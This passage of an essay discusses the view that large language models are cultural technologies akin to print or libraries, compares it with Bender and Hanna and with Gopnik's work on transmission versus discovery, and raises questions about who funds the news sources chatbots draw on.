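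Unlike Bender and Hanna, the four treat large models as a real category with something important in common, but they reject the idea that such models are minds on the way to becoming intelligent agents. Their comparison raises questions that neither "automation" nor "AI" prompts. When print spread, societies had to work out who would pay authors and who would check what publishers printed, and they eventually developed copyright, editors and libraries. A task-by-task test of a chatbot that summarises the news would measure its mistakes, but not whether the newspapers it draws on can still afford reporters or whether millions of readers now get much the same summary.

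The proposal fits a chatbot that answers from accumulated text better than it fits recent agents. In 2023 Gopnik argued, with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, that language models are good at passing on what people already know and worse than children at discovering new things. An agent that explores a game without instructions, works out the rules and wins in fewer moves than most people is discovering something, even if only about that game. Markets and libraries don't do that by themselves. The questions about who pays the reporters remain, because they concern where the information comes from, not how clever the software is.
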